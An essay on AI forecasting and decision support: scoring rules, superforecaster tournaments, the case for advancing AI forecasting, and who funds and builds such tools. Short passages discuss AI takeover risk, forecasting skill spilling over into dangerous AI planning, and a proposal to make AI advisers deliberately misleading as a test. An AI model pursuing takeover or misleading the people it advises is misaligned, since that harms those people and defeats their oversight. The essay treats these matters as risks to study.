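# AI for forecasting and decision support: how the skill is built, how it is tested and whom it serves

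## What forecasting skill is and how it is scored

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing varied evidence when no large structured dataset settles the answer. Intelligence analysts, investors and health officials do it routinely, usually without scoring their accuracy. In the 2010s psychologists ran large tournaments that scored forecasters, and in the 2020s computer scientists adopted their methods to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

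On 1 September 2011, volunteers in a forecasting tournament had to estimate the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by 31 December. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the rate at which such clashes had occurred in earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without a clash. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman caught working illegally in South Korean waters stabbed a coast guard officer to death.

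We can't tell from that one outcome whether 20% was a bad forecast, because skill shows only over many questions. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, illustrates this with a die. The correct probability of rolling a six is one in six, but when a six comes up, a reckless forecast of 100% scores better.

Statistical forecasting uses a long series of comparable cases to estimate how inputs relate to outcomes. Formulas do well where such data exist. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies in which human judges and formulas had the same information, and the formulas almost always tied or won. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) explains why that result does not carry over easily to world politics. A psychiatrist can consult records of thousands of patients, but nobody can observe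 thousands of Syrian civil wars. Statistical and judgmental forecasting still overlap. The China Sea forecasters began with a simple statistic, a count of past clashes, but used judgment to decide which cases to count and how far their forecast should depart from that record.

Stating the result as a number matters because people can take the same words to mean different odds. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* repeats a story from 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words meant odds of 3 to 1 against, but Kennedy thought the odds were much better.

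Decision support combines a probability with the other information a person needs to act on it: the available options, how each would change the chances, and how good or bad the outcomes would be. A 20% risk of a clash at sea is a reason to reroute a patrol only if rerouting lowers the risk by enough to outweigh the drawbacks.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. This is an achievement for someone whose forecasts vary, but there is also an easy way to do it.

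Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. Ana knows only this overall rate, called the base rate, so Ana forecasts 30% for every event. Ana's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone who wants to know which 30 events will happen. Ben gives 50 of the same events a 10% chance, and 5 of them happen. Ben gives the other 50 a 50% chance, and 25 of them happen. Ben's forecasts are also calibrated, but they separate likelier events from less likely ones. This ability is called discrimination, and the technical literature usually calls its measure "resolution".

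Carla sorts the events into the same two groups as Ben but says 30% and 70%. She discriminates just as well as Ben, but every forecast is 20 percentage points too high. Once enough outcomes are known, anyone can correct her forecasts by subtracting 20 points. Ana's forecasts can't be turned into Ben's this way, because they contain no information about which events are more likely.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

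The usual measure of accuracy combines both qualities. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Averaged over questions, lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, note that always saying 50% yields 0.25. Older papers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure and makes 2 the worst possible score.

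The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If f is the forecast probability of a yes, the score is ln f after a yes and ln(1 − f) after a no. It is zero for a correct forecast made with certainty and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Say the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q. The event happens with probability p, so the expected Brier score is

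p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term, (q − p)², is a penalty for misreporting and is zero only when q = p. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 worsens it to 0.25, the same score as reporting 0.5.

The expected logarithmic score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the expected score is highest. If the true chance is again 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of −0.611, while an exaggerated forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of −0.765.

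Some scoring rules that look reasonable don't reward honest forecasts. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Forecasters would learn to round every forecast to 0% or 100%.

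The two proper rules differ sharply in how they score forecasts near 0% or 100%. Someone who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, which many good forecasts can offset, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which keeps their average at minus infinity however good their other forecasts are. The difference matters for rare disasters. If the true chance is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%, the expected Brier score worsens by less than 0.0001, while the expected logarithmic score worsens by about 0.014. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance.

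Properness also depends on how organisers apply the rule. In a contest where only first place counts, a bold forecast can improve the odds of winning while worsening the expected score. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review from a research consultancy, points out a subtler problem in the IARPA tournament. The organisers averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question stayed open. If an event happened early, its question closed early, so each day counted for more in the average. On questions of the form "will this happen by that date?", forecasters could therefore gain by reporting slightly higher probabilities than they believed.

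The average Brier score also equals calibration error minus resolution plus variability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when that probability was given. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. Variability is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
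|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 10% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Carla | 30% and 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Carla's miscalibration uses up everything gained by telling the events apart, and a ranking by Brier score alone would put Carla level with Ana.

### Why raw scores on different questions do not compare

Variability depends on the questions, not the forecaster. When 5% of events happen, someone who knows only that rate gets a Brier score of 0.0475. On fair coin tosses, even the best forecaster scores 0.25.

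Real forecasting question sets differ in difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, includes two examples from a single round in September 2025. One asks whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular world record a month later, and the other asks whether a measure of expected US inflation over 30 years will be higher in a year's time. The answer to the swimming question is close to certain, while the inflation question is not far from a coin toss. A forecaster who answers mainly questions about standing records will look very skilled because those questions are easy.

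Forecasters' scores are easiest to compare fairly when everyone answers the same questions at the same time. When that is impractical, researchers can compare each score with other forecasters' scores on the same question. Mellers and colleagues did this in the 2014 study because volunteers chose which questions to answer. ForecastBench, a continuing public test of AI forecasters, adjusts scores for the estimated difficulty of the questions, and some tournaments score entrants head to head.

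### The tournaments and the superforecasters

The IARPA tournaments grew out of disappointment with experts' forecasts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had asked political professionals in 1988 for probabilities of events up to five years ahead, such as a coup against Gorbachev or a peaceful end to apartheid. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) recounts that many struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. After a National Academy of Sciences report urged the intelligence agencies to track their analysts' accuracy, IARPA funded five university teams to compete from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which used thousands of online volunteers and won in all four years.

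The project's researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without a training module of about 45 minutes on base rates, averaging and common biases. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. The first superforecasters were the 60 best performers from the first year, the top 2%, whom the researchers put into five teams of twelve. The table gives second-year Brier scores from Mellers and colleagues, halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

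| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people forecasting alone were in its last week. Everyone's accuracy improves as the deadline nears, which is another reason to distrust a score reported without its lead time.

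The top 2% of forecasters in the first year did not slide back towards the average in the second, as they should have if their results had been luck. AI Impacts cites Tetlock's figures that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between all forecasters' performance in successive years was 0.65. The superforecasters were better calibrated than the trained teams, but much of their lead came from resolution.

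The tournament cannot cleanly separate how much of the superforecasters' accuracy came from talent and how much from effort and surroundings. Across the wider pool of volunteers, accuracy was correlated with reasoning ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, but also with time spent on a question and frequent updating. The superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and only they were teamed with other superforecasters. The tournament does show that accuracy persists in people selected for it and placed in such teams.

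Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, point out that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual intelligence analysts. They were correcting a 2013 *Washington Post* column, which reported that top forecasters had beaten analysts with access to secret material by about 30%. Versions of that figure have circulated since. In the study behind the claim, which covered 139 questions, the project's best method of pooling forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' internal prediction market, where traders bet on outcomes and the price serves as the probability.

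That comparison changes both the people and the method of combining their views. When the Arb review compared the volunteers' own prediction market with the analysts' market, the two did about equally well. The volunteers' lead therefore seems to come more from how their forecasts were pooled than from amateurs being better than professionals. Technicalities and colleagues found few usable studies comparing forecasters with subject experts more broadly. In the best, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly, and in the only one that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, the forecasters did about 3% better.

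The tournament's questions also had short time horizons, typically resolving within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. The superforecasters' record therefore does not establish that they can forecast a decade ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research, expert accuracy had declined towards chance at around five years.

### Why a crowd beats most of its members

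An early example of pooling comes from the statistician Francis Galton, who reported in 1907 that when some 800 people guessed the weight of an ox at a county fair, their median guess of 1,207 pounds was within 1% of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Who predicted 2022* describes a more recent case, a forecasting contest with 508 entrants. The average of everyone's guesses scored at the 84th percentile, as did the median superforecaster taking part.

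Averaging forecasts helps partly because of arithmetic. The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90% for an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, while their mean forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. Whenever members disagree, the mean forecast has a lower squared error than the members' average, whatever the outcome.

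The median forecast can beat *most* members of a crowd over many questions, even though roughly half of them do better than it on any single yes-or-no question. The half on the right side of the median changes somewhat from question to question, so few people are there often enough to stay ahead, and a squared penalty weighs their occasional large errors heavily. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect in an experiment with 1,000 questions, most of them about facts rather than the future. The crowd's answer ranked near the 65th percentile on single questions but near the 85th over a topic of 20 questions, because even the best individuals sometimes did badly.

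Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that everyone shares, as when the stabbing in December 2011 surprised the whole crowd. Letting people see each other's answers can make their errors more alike. In the same experiment, the crowd's answer was worse when participants saw its running answer before giving their own. Discussion made members of the Good Judgment Project's teams individually more accurate, but they were exchanging news and arguments as well as numbers. A group with more accurate members can still gain less from averaging their forecasts.

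The same reasoning explains why a step called extremizing helped win the tournament. When forecasters have different pieces of good evidence, their average forecast is too close to 50%, because each of them has seen only part of the evidence. The project's algorithm therefore moved averages further from 50%, turning 70% into perhaps 90%. This helped most with large crowds of people working alone. Mellers and colleagues found it unnecessary for superforecaster teams, whose members had already shared what they knew.

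Pooling has also changed what "superforecaster level" means. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that in recent comparisons with AI, the phrase usually refers to the combined forecast of several experts. Matching that combined forecast is harder than matching the forecast of a typical member of the group.

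## The case for advancing AI forecasting ahead of other abilities

Some researchers want AI systems to become good at forecasting soon, before they develop many other abilities. They expect AI to push governments and companies to make large decisions within years, and they want reliable forecasts to be available before then. Forecasting is one part of a field they call AI for epistemics, which develops AI tools that help people find out what is true and reason well.

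The argument has four steps:

1. Rapid AI progress will force consequential decisions on people who don't know what will happen next.
2. Better forecasts and analysis would improve those decisions.
3. The tools can help only with decisions that people make after the tools exist.
4. So work that brings the tools forward is valuable, even if someone would have built them eventually.

In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Zershaaneh Qureshi makes the full argument for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Qureshi writes that advanced AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, so choices that once took years might have to be made in months. Supporting this claim would require evidence from outside the AI labs as well as inside them, because better models don't force a parliament to act until they change weapons, jobs or the economy. Forecasts must also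 be able to reduce the uncertainty involved. A government may know the odds well and still be unable to act because its allies want different things.

The claim that better forecasts would improve decisions has less support. Qureshi's examples of bad decisions include ignoring climate scientists for decades and responding poorly to early warnings about COVID-19. In both cases somebody had already made the forecast, but decision-makers lacked trust in it or the will to act, and a more accurate probability would not obviously have supplied either. Better evidence would come from comparing the decisions of people who had good forecasts with those of similar people who didn't. The forecasting tournaments of the 2010s can't provide this evidence because their organisers scored the forecasts and not what anyone did with them.

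Suppose a good enough forecasting tool would appear in July 2029 without any special effort, and special effort brings it forward to January of that year. The effort helps only with decisions made in those six months, since the tool would have been available for later ones anyway. The benefit could be very large if governments settle the rules for advanced AI in that time, and close to nothing if they don't. Making the argument therefore requires evidence about when the big decisions will come, which is itself hard to forecast.

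The case for advancing AI forecasting first also needs evidence that special effort would make it arrive sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, find it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades, since companies will build whatever is profitable. They think the possible gain may be only weeks or months for the most profitable tools, but could be many months or even years for tools that are harder to envision or sell. They think small gains could still matter because, when AI is improving quickly, a tool that lags a few months behind the best models may be much weaker than it could be.

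Qureshi illustrates such a lag with the COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived in late 2020 although researchers had proved the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s. For most of that time there was no COVID-19 to vaccinate against, so the example is better evidence for laying groundwork early than for a slow market.

An early lead can also disappear. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of automated translation in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Deep learning made earlier translation tools obsolete. Forethought concludes that a temporary lead is worth having if it comes at a crucial time or speeds up later progress.

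Supporters of the argument disagree about how many people should act on it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30% of people working to prevent existential catastrophes, such as human extinction, should already focus on useful AI applications, which include automated safety research as well as forecasting. Qureshi would like a few hundred people to work on decision-making tools, because the field is immature and some projects could do harm.

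### Differential development

Differential development means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002), under the name "differential technological development". He thought governments probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on some weapons could be fatal. But people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, for example, they can promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

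Encryption is a cleaner example. Large quantum computers could break nearly all the codes that now protect private data, so companies and governments are racing to introduce codes that can withstand them. Sandberg uses this case in *Differential Technology Development* and says the strategy works best when the safer technology acts directly on the problem and people can judge its effects in advance. It is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, or when the effects run through several steps.

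Forecasting is a poor candidate by those tests because it can help with almost any plan, good or bad, and it lowers a risk only if somebody believes the forecast and acts well on it.

Supporters of AI forecasting want it early anyway because it could help with many dangers at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that if rival parties trusted the same system, it could bring their expectations closer together. A practical reason is that one group can build a forecasting tool without anyone's permission, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually takes wide agreement. Another is that, although Qureshi expects traders to pay for financial forecasts, there is much less commercial pressure to predict other things.

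A broad argument for technologies that improve decisions can also justify building dangerous ones. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included information technology and other aids that make people smarter "individually and collectively", but also superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. One of his reasons was that a superintelligence could advise on policy. Many of today's supporters want forecasting tools to help prepare for the dangers of such systems, so they need an argument for accelerating these tools that doesn't also support accelerating superintelligence.

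### Finnveden's agenda

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden divides the field into two kinds of work. One raises AI systems' epistemic abilities, such as forecasting and strategic analysis, relative to their other abilities. The other shapes how people use and trust what AI systems discover and tell them. He writes mostly about the first kind but does not think it more important than the second.

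His proposals for use and trust include independent evaluators who would publish reports on how truthful popular AI systems are, and a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to inform policy. He would consider banning companies from paying to have other firms' chatbots favour them. He is warier of laws against AI falsehoods, because such laws could be used to push political agendas.

Finnveden contrasts AI abilities for "understanding", which include forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, with abilities for "building", which include coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He suspects, but is not confident, that the world would be safer if AI were better at understanding relative to building, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. He thinks it may be possible to advance one without the other because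 they call for different methods. An engineer can usually test a design and model it precisely, while a policy analyst has to combine messy evidence from several fields and correct for political bias.

He wants AI to be good at persuading people of true things relative to its ability to persuade them of anything, true or false. He also wants developers to be able to use what a system knows, so that less of its knowledge is available only for the system's own goals.

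Almost nobody in power wants AI systems to seize control from humans, but Finnveden thinks many people underestimate the risk. His probability of such a takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. He is fairly optimistic that rival states would find a way to stop an AI race if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. These are personal estimates for a world in which leaders hold accurate beliefs, and AI that produces accurate forecasts is only part of what that would require.

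He most values projects that will last or that will show important people what AI can do. To last, a project has to remain useful despite what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that methods relying on more computing power tend to overtake those relying on human expertise. It also has to avoid problems that companies already spend heavily on, such as making AI agents more capable in general. Two projects that meet his criteria are using AI to write and resolve many forecasting questions, and running experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth when answers are hard to check. He also wants forecasting teams inside the leading AI companies, because those companies will have the best models and he especially wants their decisions to be well informed.

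Finnveden expects different methods to suit different time ranges. For tomorrow's news, AI systems could write questions, forecast the answers and check them a day later, which would produce plenty of training data. Events one to twelve months away would provide less data, but researchers could still learn which kinds of reasoning work. Beyond a year, he expects no known outcomes to train on, so people would have to judge the reasoning using lessons from shorter forecasts. He wants those lessons in a form people can understand, such as how reliable arguments from analogy tend to be. He also proposes having a team make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible, to test whether the people they advise notice.

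The case for urgency depends partly on long-range forecasts, which are the hardest to train models on and to check. Faster AI progress would ease this problem a little, because more of the events that matter would happen within a year.

Finnveden has doubts about his own agenda. He expects much of the work that improves AI forecasting in the short run to stop mattering after a couple of years. He is only "somewhat" persuaded that such work could still be useful for alerting people to what is coming. Leaders may judge AI by how clever it seems in general and ignore forecasting benchmarks.

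Judgmental forecasting hasn't caught on widely among humans. Finnveden guesses that this is because professions change slowly and forecasting skill, though useful, isn't useful enough for good forecasters to outcompete people with experience in a profession. He thinks AI forecasting will spread more easily, since AI developers already score their models numerically and institutions will have other reasons to adopt AI.

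He also worried in 2024 that the technology might not yet be good enough to help. That concern is weaker now, because by February 2026 Forethought judged AI forecasting systems comparable to strong human performers. We can't tell from this judgement how much specialised work contributed to that performance.

### Forethought's design sketches

Forethought's series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools that people could build with near-term AI. Some would add context to misleading posts, negotiate on behalf of groups or check compliance with an agreement without exposing the parties' secrets. The part on "strategic awareness" covers three tools for understanding what is happening and what may come next.

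"Ambient superforecasting" would make a good forecast as easy to get as a web search. In one example, a user asks how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns this vague question into several precise ones whose answers can be checked later, looks up comparable past cases, searches for current information and estimates probabilities. It then explains how its precise questions might differ from what the user meant, and could warn the user if its record on such questions is weak. Forethought thinks a basic version is already within reach. The main difficulty is that past cases help least with some of the most important questions, and current models often fail to recognise when a question is unlike anything they were trained on.

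"Scenario planning on tap" would explore what might follow from an action. A user describes a situation, such as California trying to secede from the United States, and a proposed response. AI models play the main actors, while another model acts as "game master" and determines the results of their choices. The system runs the simulation hundreds of times, then reports the common outcomes and the turning points. Nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and any bias in the game master would affect every run, so hundreds of runs can agree and still be wrong.

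The remaining tool would automate open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of public information. A reader could select a politician's statement in a news story and get a short report on the likely motives behind it, with evidence for each. This would give ordinary readers some of the analysis that intelligence agencies already have. But people with private information would keep an advantage, and everyone else would have a new reason to be selective about what they reveal. Forethought also warns that plausible theories about motives are easy to generate and sometimes impossible to confirm.

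Forethought expects the main users to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools may take a lot of time and computing power to use well. The public would benefit indirectly, for instance through better news reports or forecasts inside search engines. Someone inside each organisation would have to stake their reputation on adopting the tools.

If people adopt the tools too readily, they may trust the outputs too much and make worse decisions. The tools could also help people scheme against others, especially if the richest users can buy the best forecasts. Forethought guesses that the overall effect would be good, but says this judgement is worth revisiting. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that once AI automates research and development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build such tools quickly, and getting people to trust the right ones will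 be harder.

### Whether a good forecaster needs the dangerous abilities too

To forecast whether a country will restrict exports of AI chips, a system has to read widely, understand what officials want and work out how other countries would respond. A system that does this well can probably also plan well. Qureshi acknowledges that work on forecasting might strengthen AI planning, one of the abilities that could allow AI systems to disempower humans. If forecasting skill comes mainly from general ability, AI systems may not forecast well until they are also dangerous, which would be too late to help anyone prepare, and trying to improve forecasting faster may also make them dangerous sooner.

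The usual reply is that people can make a forecasting tool available sooner without making AI models more capable. A model's general ability limits what the tool can do, but someone still has to collect the data, write the software around the model, test the forecasts and persuade institutions to use them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want people to do as much of this as possible in advance. They accept that work on learning algorithms, and usually on the basic designs of models, is too general to speed up for one application alone.

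Suppose models become able to give useful strategic forecasts one January and become dangerous planners the next. If institutions need eighteen months to build, test and trust a forecasting tool, it arrives six months too late. If preparation cuts that delay to three months, the tool arrives nine months before the danger, even though the models are no more capable. But preparation could not put the tool in place first if models gained both abilities at the same time.

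Finnveden's contrast between understanding and building gives mixed support for expecting such a gap. It suggests that people could improve forecasting without doing much for robotics or AI research. But if building has better feedback, as he thinks, AI may by default become good at building first. Short-range forecasts are an exception because researchers can check them quickly, which makes them easier to improve. But they help less with decisions whose consequences take years to appear.

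Supporters also argue that any side effects would be small. Qureshi points out that companies already invest billions in general AI, so a few forecasting projects would add little. Qureshi also recommends choosing lower-risk tools, such as fact-checkers, over tools that rely on strategic planning. Some of Forethought's ideas need care by that standard. Its scenario planner, for example, might search for places where a small change could swing the outcome, and that information would also be useful to someone plotting to take power. For applications that would speed up AI in general, Forethought proposes weighing the benefit of having the tool sooner against the preparation time people would lose.

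A company can also shift the emphasis by using its existing models differently. Finnveden can imagine leading AI companies continuously working to make their systems strong forecasters and strategic analysts, and sharing those abilities with other institutions. He can just as easily imagine them using AI almost entirely for technical research. To him, this suggests that the outcome may still be open, though he admits it might only reflect his own ignorance.

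## Who funds and builds AI forecasting

Charities fund AI forecasting mostly to help governments and AI companies make better decisions about catastrophic risks. Investors back startups that sell forecasts, often to financial firms. In early 2026 an important charitable funder closed its forecasting programme. By September two startups had each sought or raised more than that funder had planned to spend on its call for AI forecasting projects.

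### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) planned to give $8–10 million for work on "AI for forecasting" and "AI for sound reasoning". A typical project would receive $100,000 to $1 million and last six months to two years. Its main writers were Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto. Lukas Finnveden gave substantial input, and the request partly follows his agenda for AI for epistemics.

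The forecasting half covered systems that answer questions themselves and tools for related tasks, such as writing new questions to train and test AI forecasters, explaining the reasoning behind a probability, or breaking a vague worry into things people can measure. The other half covered tests of whether AI models are truthful and consistent and will disagree with their users, along with tools such as fact-checkers. One suggested tool would read a debate and propose bets for the two sides to make. Tereick and Prieto were less sure about this half and expected to fund fewer projects in it.

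The funders wanted forecasts to be relevant as well as accurate. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no clear reason to do anything differently, however much the election matters. An estimate of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful to a government choosing the tax. Applicants could strengthen their case by showing that important decision-makers wanted the product, but the funders did not require this.

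In the call, Tereick and Prieto also suggested that leading general-purpose models might match superforecasters before 2030 without special training or forecasting software. This weakened the case for some of the projects the call invited. If they were right, a grant for a more accurate forecaster would produce only a temporary lead. Their case for funding work on sound reasoning was stronger, because they expected AI companies to fix glaring factual errors, which put customers off, but to neglect subtler biases that do not hurt sales.

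Tereick and Prieto, like Qureshi, considered whether such work might speed up dangerous AI abilities and judged it more likely to do good than harm, partly because the sums were modest.

Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications to its Forecasting Fund on 7 February 2026 and announced on 25 February that it was winding the fund down. It said it would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. The fund closed on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

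Neither notice gives a reason for the closure. Coefficient Giving may have lost confidence in forecasting, or may have wanted to judge forecasting projects alongside its other AI grants. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether AI forecasting is worth funding.

### The argument over charitable funding

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, have argued that charities should stop funding forecasting altogether. *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post on the movement's online forum, estimates that the movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, with little to show for it. Its author was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market site, for about a year. The post argues that malaria charities can point to lives saved and animal welfare groups to hens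 freed from cages, but forecasting groups cannot show that they have improved decisions. It adds that if forecasts were very useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, whereas it has gone largely to platforms and tools.

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that the institute's work has informed important decisions but that it can't publish many of the details because they are confidential. Rosenberg acknowledged his own interest and said he was really uncertain whether the research will have enough impact. Funders who see the confidential cases may be able to judge them, but outsiders can't. Rosenberg also compared the institute to think tanks, whose influence is similarly hard to measure. The comparison explains why good evidence is scarce but doesn't show that the institute's work has had an impact.

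The $100 million is the critic's estimate, and much of it paid for forecasting by humans. AI may address part of the complaint by making forecasts much cheaper. But the critic's main objection is that people don't use forecasts to make better decisions, and cheaper forecasts will change that only if cost was what stopped them.

Another commenter observed that Rosenberg's defence relied almost entirely on AI examples, and concluded that forecasting should compete with AI safety projects for money. Rosenberg broadly agreed that funders should compare the two. Under its new arrangement, Coefficient Giving comes close to doing so, at least for grants made through its AI fund.

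Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who writes a newsletter about the field, learned that a grant connected with it would not be renewed. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) writes that prediction markets are generally hard to connect with real decisions. Sempere thinks financial markets handle this better, because someone who buys a stake in a company is forecasting its success and acting on the forecast at the same time.

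### What grants, prizes and fellowships paid for

Rosenberg founded the Forecasting Research Institute with Philip Tetlock and others. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists $6.3 million in grants from Open Philanthropy over three years to build a forecasting platform and test forecasting methods. Rosenberg says most of the institute's funding has gone to forecasts about AI and to automating forecasting research. The institute's best-known product from the automation work is ForecastBench, which no competing company controls.

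Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch* records a $356,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to the startup FutureSearch in May 2025, for research on writing forecasting questions automatically. Open Philanthropy considered the supply of questions a key bottleneck and said the results would be free to the public.

Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and build a scored record, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in May 2022 to develop its platform, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus* (2026). It now runs tournaments for forecasting bots, programs that make forecasts without human help. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts the prize money at $175,000 a year. Most of it goes to a $50,000 tournament that starts every four months, and a smaller contest offers $1,000 every two weeks.

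OpenAI and Anthropic give entrants free use of their models. Finnveden hoped that leading AI companies would do much more and create in-house forecasting teams.

The prizes are too small to support a serious company, but they give developers a reason to let someone else score their work. They also produce some public knowledge about methods. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) requires bots to explain each forecast in a comment. Their makers must let Metaculus inspect the code and must be willing to share either the code or a description of how the bot works, so a company can compete without giving its code to rivals. In May 2026 Metaculus published a synthesis of 11 of its own analyses, a study of the search services that bots use and a collection of advice from bot makers.

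The Future of Life Foundation funded the *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, a twelve-week program in the summer of 2025. Fellows would build pilot versions of AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. The fellowship offered $25,000 to $50,000, advice from experts and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The foundation's announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, describes the subject as one that "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

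At the fellowship Sempere met Gordon Brander, who used AI assistants to write a first version of a scenario-planning tool while Sempere was travelling around the United States. The user answers questions about a possible future, and the tool then analyses the forces at work and how they connect. Forethought's "scenario planning on tap" is a similar but more ambitious idea that would run hundreds of simulations. Sempere was very impressed with Brander's tool. Brander's speed suggests that building a prototype is no longer the hard part, but it isn't evidence that the tool improves anyone's plans.

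### The companies

Forecasting startups generally use models from the large AI developers and add software that gathers evidence and combines several estimates. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) names FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen as the main examples. All three let customers ask what would happen if another event occurred first.

**FutureSearch** sells forecasts to anyone. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tested the service by asking whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 in credits, the system gave a probability of 7%, an explanation and a list of 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The three forecasts could still share a mistake, but the explanation lets a customer check the evidence for a particular forecast, which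 a good average score does not.

**Mantic** is a London-based company started in 2024 by Toby Shevlane and Ben Day, who has a doctorate in machine learning. It grew out of Shevlane's work at Google DeepMind, where he needed probabilities for world events that mattered to AI development. Its system splits a question into parts, gives them to several AI agents and merges their findings into one probability. Mantic has trained some models specifically for forecasting. It also builds on outside models, and those it has named include GPT-6 and Kimi K3.

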